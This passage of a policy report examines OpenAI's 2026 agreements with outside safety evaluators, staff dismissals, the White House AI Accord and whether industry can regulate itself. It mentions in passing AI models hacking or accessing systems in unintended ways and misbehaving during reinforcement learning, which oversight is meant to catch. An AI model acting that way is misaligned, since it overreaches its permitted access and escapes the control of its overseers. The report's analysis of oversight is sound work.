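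OpenAI's version is narrower. The agreements of 16 November cover short projects, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.
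- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of employee-like access. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of the evaluators Amodei proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so the headline deserves some caution, but the limits the article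 lists come from OpenAI and the assessors.

Four months is still an improvement. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". But more time does not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

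Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the fear could weaken an assessment either way, because employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed may avoid them all.

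### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September extended the idea of outside checks to companies that had promised much less. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it along with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The signatories promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

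That promise covers the summer's failures, but nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards in regular meetings. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it little access and still claim to have complied. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February 2027, so by December it had given no official view on whether the steps should become law.

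OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. That goes beyond what OpenAI said, and Altman had promised to bring in evaluators before the Accord existed. If anything, the Accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet, because it requires an outside assessment but not employee-like access.

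Public promises can gain some legal force even without a law on AI. California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. If a court agrees, a company that signs the Accord and ignores it could face a similar claim. The drawback is that careful lawyers would then advise companies to promise less or to promise more vaguely.

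### Self-interest and the need for government

Executives who ask for limits on their own industry invite suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could protect its position.

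Exempting small companies from rules does not entirely remove the suspicion. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups say such thresholds don't spare them the burden. For example, a large customer may demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

There are also good reasons to think that Amodei means what he says. Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Such an agency could stop Anthropic's next model as easily as a rival's. Zvi writes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state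 laws, which a company seeking one weak national rule would be expected to favour.

Companies need government for some kinds of restraint. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so two developers that agreed to train more slowly could end up in court. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for reasons like this. A law would also bind developers that would otherwise gain an advantage by refusing to join a voluntary pact. But Amodei, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, argues that passing laws takes too long and that companies should set standards together in the meantime. This is reasonable as a stopgap, but it would leave the companies to write the first draft of their own regulation.

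The design of a rule matters more than an executive's motives for proposing it, because even a sincere executive can propose a rule that suits his company. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on an ability scale and a rival's score 80. If a law let each improve by at most 10% a year, they would reach about 133 and 106 after three years, and the rival could never catch up. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after one year, while the rival could keep improving until it drew level. Amodei's November outline includes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. These limits might restrict the leaders first, since the leaders have probably automated more of their research than anyone else, but the limits could also preserve the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's response to a proposed ceiling would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a speed limit.
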